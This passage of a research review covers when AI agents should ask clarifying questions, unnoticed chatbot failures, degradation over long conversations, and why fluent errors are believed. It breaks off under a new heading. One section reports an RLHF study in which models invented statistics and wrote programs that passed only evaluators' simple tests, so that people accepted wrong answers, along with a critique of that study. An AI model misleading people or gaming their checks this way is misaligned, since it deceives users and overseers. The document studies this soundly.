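The 56% includes some cases that were not errors. If a user asked for a draft of a job offer, the agent would be right to stop without sending it, but the automatic checker would count the unsent offer as a failure. Li, Cao and colleagues separated these cases in a smaller group of failures. Of the 205 failures that were not correct stops, users judged 46% done at delivery and 27% done after seeing the result. If real users accepted 27% of errors after seeing the result, *d* would be at most 0.73. With the times in the customer-table example, the expected loss from answering would then be at least 4.4 minutes, so the 3-minute question would be worth asking.

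### What simulated users leave out

All of these experiments used simulated users, which do not get tired or annoyed, so none of the results includes the burden that questions place on real users. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. It had a complete report and answered every question it could, which probably makes asking look more useful than it would be with a busy developer.

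PersonaCUABench may instead be biased against asking. The simulated users added details that were not in the task in 78% of their answers, and 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Agents that received a contradictory answer had an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others that asked. Some added details are reasonable, because people have preferences that their instructions omit, but following the user's answer can lower the score when the checker still expects the original task. The failure of forced questions is therefore weaker evidence against asking than it appears.

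Careful design can reduce these problems. Yang, Gun and colleagues gave their simulated user a short list of facts and told it to decline questions about anything else. Human reviewers found no breach of its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. But a simulated user that reliably follows its guidelines may still not answer as a typical person would. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a comparison in which 451 people took the place of simulated users in an earlier test. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. A real office worker might say "just the usual" when asked which kind of clean-up they mean.

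### Training a model to choose between asking and answering

Two recent methods are meant to teach models when a question is worth asking. One of them, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's BACE, was designed for a shopping game. A customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view, and the model has to work out which one they mean. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each clarifying question. It may ask up to three.

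The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 2 points, so the rule says to ask when (1 − *p*) × 2 is greater than 0.1, that is, when *p* is below 0.95. With two equally likely jackets, a guess loses 1 point on average compared with a certain answer, so the model should clearly ask. BACE teaches this in four steps:

1. A program that knows the right item works out a short series of questions that would identify it. A language model learns to imitate these questions and the final answer.
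2. The researchers freeze that model, so its weights no longer change. At each turn, it writes one possible question and one possible answer.
3. A separate program keeps a list of the items that still fit the customer's replies.
4. A small added component, the chooser, estimates how many points each of the two options will eventually earn, and picks the higher. The researchers first train it by playing out both options from the same point in the conversation, and then by letting it play thousands of games. Only the chooser learns from the results.

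Before any training, the underlying model asked questions in 51.9% of the games that needed none and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones, and it scored lower than a model that never asked. With BACE, it scored an average of 0.940 points, and more than 99% of its decisions followed a simple rule of asking as long as more than one item remained on the list. Its score was higher than those of two other reinforcement-learning methods, but the imitation model from step 1 had already scored 0.938.

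Deciding whether to ask is much easier in the game than in ordinary use. The game gives the model a list of possible items, and an unambiguous request comes with a list of one, which shows that no question is needed. In ordinary use, the model gets no list of the things that "clean up" could mean. The scripted customer also always answers correctly, so questions almost always narrow the list.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk that also rewards the content of a question. One of their examples is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. Training works as follows:

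1. The model tries each request several times. In each attempt it may ask a simulated user up to three questions before it answers.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply and once without it. The question's reward depends on the information gain, log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply).
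3. At the end, the model earns a score for the accuracy of its answer. It also earns 0.3 for having asked about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly brings no bonus or penalty.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the more successful attempts more likely.

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the information gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for asking the question is about 0.42. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero. In the table example, a model without this training asked "Could you provide more context?", got back a restatement of the question, and answered wrongly. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and then gave the right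 figure.

On a set of financial questions, the trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.581 before this stage of training. When trained without the bonuses and penalties in step 3, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. Removing the information-gain reward had less effect on how often it asked, but the answers it gave after asking were worse. The two rewards therefore seem to teach partly different skills, though each result comes from a single training run.

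Both methods need information that ordinary conversations lack. BACE's first step depends on knowing the right item, and CIGAsk needs the correct answer and a label for whether each request is ambiguous. CIGAsk's bonuses are also the same whatever the stakes. Taken alone, they favour asking whenever a request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous, whether a mistake would waste a minute or a day.

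### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both cover ambiguous requests. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. By default, it should attempt the task, state its assumptions and mention what other information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt.

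Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of an instruction, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a person can greatly delay a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making clear, reversible choices. It should take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

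The main difference between the documents is that OpenAI's generally calls for a first attempt with the assumptions stated, while Anthropic's generally calls for a question if the ambiguity is genuine, and leaves the model to judge whether it is. Given the customer table, a model following OpenAI's document might return 960 rows and a note, while one following Anthropic's might ask what "clean up" means. The two differ less when an agent is about to delete rows from the only copy, since under both the model should weigh the harm a mistake would do. Both companies revise these documents, so later editions may differ.

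### The case against asking often

If most requests are clear enough to answer, even a fairly selective model will ask many unnecessary questions. In the financial data that Li, Wu and Meng used, about 16 of every 100 requests were ambiguous. A model that asks for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones would question roughly 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones. About six in ten of its questions would be about requests that were already clear.

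Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking a question. It interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. Because of the third drawback, *c* is not fixed. A worker may welcome one question about a table but resent the fifth, and may then start to answer without thinking. This lowers *q* for every later question, including the important ones. In 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, a language model grader judged some of them unnecessary.

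An agent can often avoid asking a question by doing some work first. It can read last month's report to see how the office counted customers, much as the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking about it. It can also make a mistake quicker to repair. In the example where restoring the only copy of the table takes 300 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 15 minutes. If the agent saves a copy first, so that repair takes 10 minutes, and the worker has a 90% chance of noticing an error, the expected loss falls to 1.95 minutes and the agent can go ahead without asking.

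## Misreadings that nobody reports

Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on how likely the office worker is to notice a wrong guess. Records of real conversations offer some evidence, because they show whether users object to wrong answers. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) defines an invisible failure as one in which the user gives no overt sign of a problem.

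The user may have noticed such a failure even if the record doesn't show it. Suppose the worker sees that an 880-row table is wrong, closes the chat and removes the duplicates by hand. The record looks the same as if the worker had pasted the table into Friday's report without noticing the error.

### True answers to the wrong request, and false answers to the right one

In a silent mismatch, the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user accepts it. Suppose the worker wants an accurate count of customers. The model deletes the 120 rows without phone numbers and reports that the table now has 880 rows, all with phone numbers. That is true, but the company has 960 customers, and the table contains only 840 of them, 40 of whom appear twice.

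Potts and Sudhof use the term "confidence trap" for cases where the answer is false and the user accepts it. Here the model might correctly interpret the worker's request to remove the duplicates, but miss 15 of them because the names are spelled slightly differently. It then returns 975 rows with a message that no duplicates remain.

Checking the model's statements against the table can reveal the 15 missed duplicates. The same check reveals no error in the 880-row table, because that table is wrong only for the worker's purpose. A silent assumption leads to a silent mismatch only if the model guesses wrong and the user doesn't react. If the worker had wanted the incomplete rows deleted, the same unexplained choice would have done no harm.

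### Failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Shaikh and colleagues also used. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote most of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure.

It classed 79% of these failures as invisible and 12% as visible, meaning the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request. The other 9% were mixed, because the user reacted to some problems but not others. If these labels are right, a company that looks only for complaints and corrections will miss most of its chatbot's failures.

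The most common kind was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops with the request unresolved and the user says nothing about it. Silent mismatches and confidence traps were the next two most common, and each was more common than visible failures. One conversation could have several of these labels.

The type of failure also varied with the subject of the conversation. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual subjects. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where a fault is hard to miss if the program doesn't run. There is no equivalent test for whether a well-written story is the one the user had in mind.

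### What silence can and cannot show

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. These users had no later message in which to object, so almost any failure in their conversations counts as invisible. In conversations with more than one turn, 50% of failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that one-turn conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although the researchers say they do not. Users reacted to at least part of the problem in 13,189 failed conversations. If all of these had more than one turn, and they made up half of the failures in longer conversations, the other half would be about 13,000 invisible failures. That would leave about 36,000, nearly three-quarters of the total, from one-turn conversations.

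The 50% figure is therefore a better guide to how often people let a failure pass when they could easily have mentioned it, but it doesn't show how many of them noticed the failure. Some simulated users judged failed website tasks to be done, which suggests that missing an error is common, but real users may also notice an error and decide it isn't worth another message.

The labels are uncertain too. Three models first tagged each conversation for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus 4.6 then assigned the final labels from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agree more often. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For silent mismatches, kappa was 0.50 when the two models read the conversations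 and 0.73 when they read the reports. But if a report is wrong, both models can agree on the wrong label.

A silent mismatch is particularly hard to label because the annotator has to know what the user wanted. If the whole conversation is "Clean up the customer table" and an 880-row table, no annotator, human or model, can tell whether the user wanted incomplete rows deleted. An annotator with the same default reading as the model that answered will overlook a mismatch, while one with a different default may report a mismatch when the user was satisfied. So the 79% figure could be too high or too low.

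### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. To estimate the effect, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, and the Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 4.6) answer 2,000 one-turn requests from WildChat. The share of conversations with a failure fell from 41.7% with the original answers to under 10% with the new ones.

Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although three of the four models (all but GPT-4.1) also helped label the answers.

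The failure rate fell by more than three-quarters, but the share of answers tagged with a silent assumption fell by only a little over a third, from 15.8% of the original answers to 10.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 4.6 also gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, up from 17.2% in the originals.

This suggests that models have improved more slowly at stating their assumptions than at many other things. The evidence is weak, though, because the models that assigned the tags often disagreed about what counts as a silent assumption (kappa = 0.20). Many of the assumptions they tagged may also have been correct guesses.

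### Which users speak up

Whether a failure becomes visible depends on the user as well as the model. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the user's fluency, meaning how skilfully they worked with the model, in each of about 21,000 WildChat conversations. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent.

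Part of this difference comes from how the study measured fluency. Sonnet 4.5 judged it from the conversation, using signs such as whether the user refined an answer over several turns or passively accepted it. A user who objects to a wrong answer therefore tends to look more fluent, and the objection also makes the failure visible.

Fluent users also had more failures, in 64% of their conversations compared with 24% for the least fluent, probably because they attempted harder tasks. Although fluent users reacted to a much larger share of failures, about 26% of conversations with the most fluent users contained a failure that went at least partly unmentioned, compared with 21% for the least fluent. After allowing for fluency and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that failures on more complex tasks were less likely to be visible.

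### How an early guess persists

A user may correct a misreading later in the conversation without realising it happened. The office worker might add, "The board wants to know how many customers we have," and the model could drop its earlier reading and restore the 120 deleted rows. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use details that arrive late.

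Researchers took instructions from standard tests and split each into several messages. One maths problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed by separate messages about how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Jay makes 20 an hour and wants 60, so a model that answers before it receives the message about melting would say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because two snowballs melt every 15 minutes and he gains only 12 an hour.

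The experiment worked as follows:

1. A simulated user sends the piece that states the overall goal.
2. The model replies however it likes, with a question, a comment or a full answer.
3. The simulated user reveals at most one more piece, choosing one that fits the model's reply.
4. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has no pieces left. The model gets credit for its best attempt.

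Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model received it in full at the start. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths problems and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models kept about 95% of their original scores when they received the same pieces together in one message, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause of the drop.

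Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to premature answers. On the maths and programming tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The researchers did not control when a model answered, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of this gap.

The length of the answers also suggests that models keep old guesses. Their correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces over a conversation than when it came all at once. Laban and colleagues think the models kept code from earlier attempts that the user's later messages had made unnecessary.

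A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation lowers the model's scores. At the end of some conversations, the user told GPT-4o that its previous answers were wrong and repeated every piece of the instruction. This raised its score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. When it received the same pieces in a single message in a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The model had all the information in both cases, but it did worse with its old answers still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start again.

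The simulated user rarely objected to a wrong answer and usually just supplied the next detail. Real users sometimes do this too, especially if they haven't noticed the error, but many would say the answer was wrong. Laban and colleagues believe the problem is worse in real conversations, because those contain more confusion than their simple simulated ones. It may be less severe for users who correct mistakes promptly.

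### Whether newer models still get lost

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models and included users who change their minds. In the paper's example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan, changes the location to Brooklyn, or moves on to booking a table. Each conversation ends with a request taken from an existing test, so the researchers can check the final answer automatically.

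These are the percentages of final requests that GPT 5.5 answered correctly:

| What happened during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gave the full request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| The user added details twice | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| The user changed details twice | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| The user switched tasks twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
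| The user did all of these | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The second row most closely matches an underspecified instruction whose missing details arrive later. On maths, GPT 5.5 lost only three points, compared with 21 for GPT-4.1 in the earlier study. The newer model evidently handles late details well in short problems, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. GPT 5.5 still lost 19 points on search. The coding figures come from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

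Switching tasks caused the largest losses on maths and database queries. Some of the losses came from misidentifying the current request. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, but only 82% after two switches.

In database conversations with task switches, telling GPT 5.5 what the user wanted at every turn raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with the full request. A model can therefore do worse because of earlier turns even when it has a correct statement of the current request.

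*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a related error in which models treat something as still in effect because the user once mentioned it. The office worker might ask the model to delete incomplete rows, then decide to keep them, then ask for standard date formats. A model making this error would format the dates correctly but return a table still missing 120 customers.

Training can reduce the problem when the only difficulty is that details arrive late. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B learned to wait for the whole request before answering. Training on another model's examples of waiting raised its score on instructions split into pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%, and training on its own examples raised it to 70.1%. Sticking with an early guess thus seems to be partly a habit that developers can train away.

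### When users do react

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence on what real users do when a conversation goes badly, drawn from 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which a model labels and groups conversations, and gave the researchers only the grouped results to protect users' privacy.

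Their subject was friction, meaning anything in a conversation that impedes or slows the user's progress towards their goal. It includes misunderstandings, wrong answers and repeated requests for clarification. Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations, with these causes:

- In 42.0% of those conversations, a vague request and the model's misreading of it compounded each other.
- In 38.6%, the friction came from the model, mostly because it could not do what the user wanted.
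- In 19.4%, it came from the user, nearly always because the request left something out.

By these figures, a vague request and a misreading combined to cause friction in about one in five of all the conversations.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Most often they made a repair, correcting the misunderstanding directly or supplying what was missing. Repairs led to a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases, and asking questions to check for a misunderstanding did so in 67.1%.

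Some more specific responses worked even better. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases, asking for a simpler output in 80.3% and correcting a factual error in 76.8%. Rephrasing the same request tended to work less well. So the office worker would probably do better to write "Put back the customers without phone numbers" than to ask for a clean-up again in different words.

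The comparison doesn't prove that the wording of the reply made the difference. Someone who can challenge a model's reasoning probably knows the subject well, and that knowledge may be why the conversation succeeds. The labelling model labelled an outcome as productive if the conversation led to clarification, learning or a better result, but nobody checked whether the final answer was right.

The accuracy of the labels is hard to assess. While developing each category, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. This shows they could make the instructions fit those examples, but it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other conversations.

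### Why friction and invisible failure are different measures

Potts and Sudhof found that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of failures, while Shao and colleagues found that users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the percentages have different denominators.

A failure is a bad result, whether or not anyone reacts to it. Friction is something that gets in the user's way during the conversation, even if the result is good. The customer-table request could lead to any of these conversations, which the two studies would probably count as follows:

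| What happens | Potts and Sudhof | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The worker gets 880 rows, uses them and never replies | Invisible failure, if the annotator recognises it | Probably no friction |
| The worker gets 880 rows, objects, and receives the right table | Visible failure | Productive friction |
| The worker and the model spend several turns settling what "clean up" means, and the first table is right | No failure | Productive friction |

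A study of friction tends to leave out silent mismatches because they slow nobody down at the time. The problems it includes are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so it isn't surprising that users tried to fix most of them. The high rate of active recovery is therefore weak evidence of how often users notice misreadings.

The studies also cover different people and models. WildChat gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, whereas the Claude.ai data come from people using their own accounts two years later. The studies give no reason to think that behaviour changed dramatically, from 79% silence to 78.7% recovery.

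Some users in the newer data left little evidence either way. Shao and colleagues classed a conversation as "direct use" if the user seemed to take the answer as it was, without edits or follow-up questions. Direct use fell as the stakes rose, from 21% of the least important tasks to 13% of those where a mistake could do serious or irreversible harm. If the office worker sent an 880-row table to the board without editing it or asking anything further, the conversation would look like a success.

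## Why fluent errors are believed

An office worker who sends an 880-row table to the board may well have looked it over first. The columns line up, every row has a phone number, and the model's covering note is clear and correctly spelled. None of this shows whether the company has 880 customers, but it could still make the worker more confident in the table. One possible reason is that people tend to believe statements that are easy to take in, a tendency psychologists were studying decades before chatbots.

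### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. The fluency of a text is how easily it reads, apart from whether it is true. (The fluency that Potts and Sudhof measured is something else, a user's skill at working with a model.)

In Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students more often judged a statement true when its colour stood out. Since colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, ease of reading seems to have made the difference. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

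The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments has not always appeared in later tests. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them true more often. After combining their results with published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

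The evidence about repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the inflated results that small studies tend to report. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time. Another is that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so the statement seems to fit better with what the person knows.

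Colour changed people's judgements less than repetition did, but this doesn't show that ease of reading matters less than familiarity. In the *Peer Review File* published with the meta-analysis, two reviewers note that nobody has matched the two methods for how much easier they make a statement feel. Repetition may make people more likely to believe an assumption that a chatbot restates in every message. A single well-written answer is closer to the colour experiments, where the evidence is weaker.

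Using ease as a guide to truth can be sensible when the two usually go together. In the five experiments reported in *Truth feels easy*, 712 participants judged true statements easier to read than false ones, though not when they didn't know whether a statement was true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn from experience that ease and truth go together. When an experiment reversed this relationship in a learning phase, participants later judged the easier statements less true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case for repetition, using a formal model in which believing repeated statements more improves accuracy as long as the source usually tells the truth.

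### What polish is worth as evidence

To write a clear account of how they cleaned the customer table, a colleague has to understand the table, find time to write and probably reread the result. People who know the subject and take care are more likely to do this, so clear writing is an imperfect sign of knowledge and care. A language model can produce an equally clear account whether or not it has the information to answer correctly, and whichever interpretation of "clean up" it has followed.

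Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

P(wrong | polished) = P(polished | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(polished | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(polished | right) × P(right)]

Suppose that colleagues and a model are both wrong 10% of the time. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Writer | Right answers that are polished | Wrong answers that are polished | Chance that a polished answer is wrong |
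|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 80% | 20% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) = 2.7% |
| Model | 99% | 99% | 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.891) = 10% |

Colleagues polish right answers four times as often as wrong ones, so polish cuts the odds of an error to a quarter of what they were. The model polishes both equally often, so polish leaves the chance of an error at 10%. A reader who judged 100 polished answers from the model as if colleagues had written them would expect about three errors and get ten.

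The reader also loses a warning sign. With these figures, a colleague's unpolished answer has a 31% chance of being wrong, so the reader knows to check it first. The model hardly ever gives an unpolished answer, and when it does, the chance of error is still 10%.

A model that was wrong only 2% of the time would still be safer to rely on overall than the colleagues, even though its polish would be no evidence that a given answer was right. The danger is that readers keep treating polish as a sign of accuracy. The reversal experiment showed that people can learn a new relationship between ease and truth, but to learn it from a chatbot they would have to find out which of its answers were wrong.

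Errors from misread instructions probably fit the model's row of the table even better than factual errors do. A factual error may contradict the rest of the answer, but in a silent mismatch every detail can be correct.

### An audit of visible signs of error

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested whether right and wrong answers look alike. They used a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple provides on its devices for other companies' apps. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong.

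They then measured 15 features that a user could see in each answer, including its length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. They tested whether two programs could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones using only these features.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The two programs scored 0.548 and 0.566, so even the better one would put such a pair in the right order only about 57 times in 100.

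Pandey and colleagues describe these scores as equivalent to chance, meaning reliably below 0.60, the lowest score they thought a useful filter could have. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from 0.525 to 0.571, so right and wrong answers probably do differ, but by too little to help a user. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence didn't help either, because it averaged almost 99 whether the answers were right or wrong.

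The same test on three other small models gave 0.542 for Gemma, 0.591 for Llama and 0.641 for Ministral. The paper states that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than those of any other model tested, but Gemma's score is slightly lower, which contradicts this. Ministral's score suggests that appearance can be a little more informative for some models.

No people took part in the audit. The programs analyzed the form of each answer but not its claims, which a user who knows the subject can judge. The results come mainly from one small model, which was usually wrong on these questions and whose version the researchers did not record. They support the assumption behind the Bayes example for that model, but larger models might differ.

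#### Asking five times

Pandey and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no access to the inside of the model. A program asks the same question five times and withholds the answer if the replies disagree too much. On 103 factual questions, the percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 44 | 59 | 0 |
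| Ask five times and compare | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The share of answers that were correct rose from 43% to 83%, but the model gave 20 fewer correct answers and left most questions unanswered. The share of 76 false-premise questions that it answered confidently, instead of declining or correcting the premise, fell from 75% to under 3%.

Comparing five replies takes about five times as much computing as generating one. Signals taken from a single answer were weaker. The best of these, answer length, reached an AUROC of 0.680 on maths problems, compared with 0.789 for comparing five replies, and was nearly useless on factual questions.

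Like asking twice, asking five times does not catch an instruction that the model misreads the same way every time.

### How hidden errors survive training

Developers can most easily train away the errors that they or their raters notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, of which 60 are visible to an ordinary reader and 40 are hidden, and that training then removes 50 of the visible errors and 10 of the hidden ones.

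| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| After training | 10 | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The share of errors that are hidden nearly doubles, even though training has not added any errors or made any more convincing. A user who rejects only the visible errors is better off, because they now accept 30 wrong answers instead of 40.

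But users may check less carefully when they see visible errors fall by 83%, even though hidden errors fall by only 25%. Suppose a user used to catch half of the 40 hidden errors and miss the other 20. If the drop in visible errors persuades them to stop checking, they will miss all 30 hidden errors that remain, even though the model makes fewer than half as many errors in total as before.

### Training on human approval

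Training could also make errors more convincing if it rewards answers that merely look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is post-training that rewards answers people prefer.

They worked with two small models, one for each task:

- For question answering, the model read about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them.
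- For programming, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python programming experience. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For question answering, the researchers tried two sources of reward, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

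| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and took slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

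On the reading questions, the trained model made its wrong answers more convincing with consistent arguments and invented evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

Fluency does not explain the programming result. Training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because evaluators tended to write a few simple tests. After training, wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read than before, so evaluators had to rely on those tests.

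#### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the question-answering task, the program that assigned rewards was not given the passage, so it could not check which answers were correct. The software also cut the model's passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can still learn to write convincing answers, even though it can't learn to give correct ones.

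Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the version with general preferences and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. In another run with the newer model, they made the missing information unavailable again. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the choice of model and other changes to the set-up also mattered.

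Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short. By their account, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often have to judge with limited information too. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment does not show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

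The objection is convincing for questions whose answers a grader can look up. But a grader often can't look up what the writer of an ambiguous instruction meant, just as the reward program couldn't look up the answer in the passage. The flaw in the experiment may therefore be a normal condition of training on ambiguous instructions. Nobody has tested whether it has the same effect there, and Wen and colleagues' figures are not an estimate of that effect.

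### How confident users are, and why

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. The experiments had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. For multiple-choice questions, they worked like this:

1. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probability it gave to each possible answer.
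2. The model wrote an explanation for the answer it considered most likely.
3. A participant read the question and the explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its answer a 0.46 probability of being right, while the reader gives it 0.95. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers match how often those answers are right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers describes the calibration gap as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know."

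Participants tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50–63% right. People used to better results from a chatbot could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

When the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths, participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Trust in what is easy to read does not explain this result, because the longer explanations took more effort to read. People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality, although the longer explanations may also have contained more reasons.

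A model's stated confidence also affects how confident people are in their own answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Some saw a model's answer, and others also saw the model's confidence in it. Both groups became more confident in their own answers, but the increase was larger in the group that saw the model's confidence. This comparison isolates the effect of stating a confidence level, but it does not test fluency.

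### Whether ease of reading is the cause

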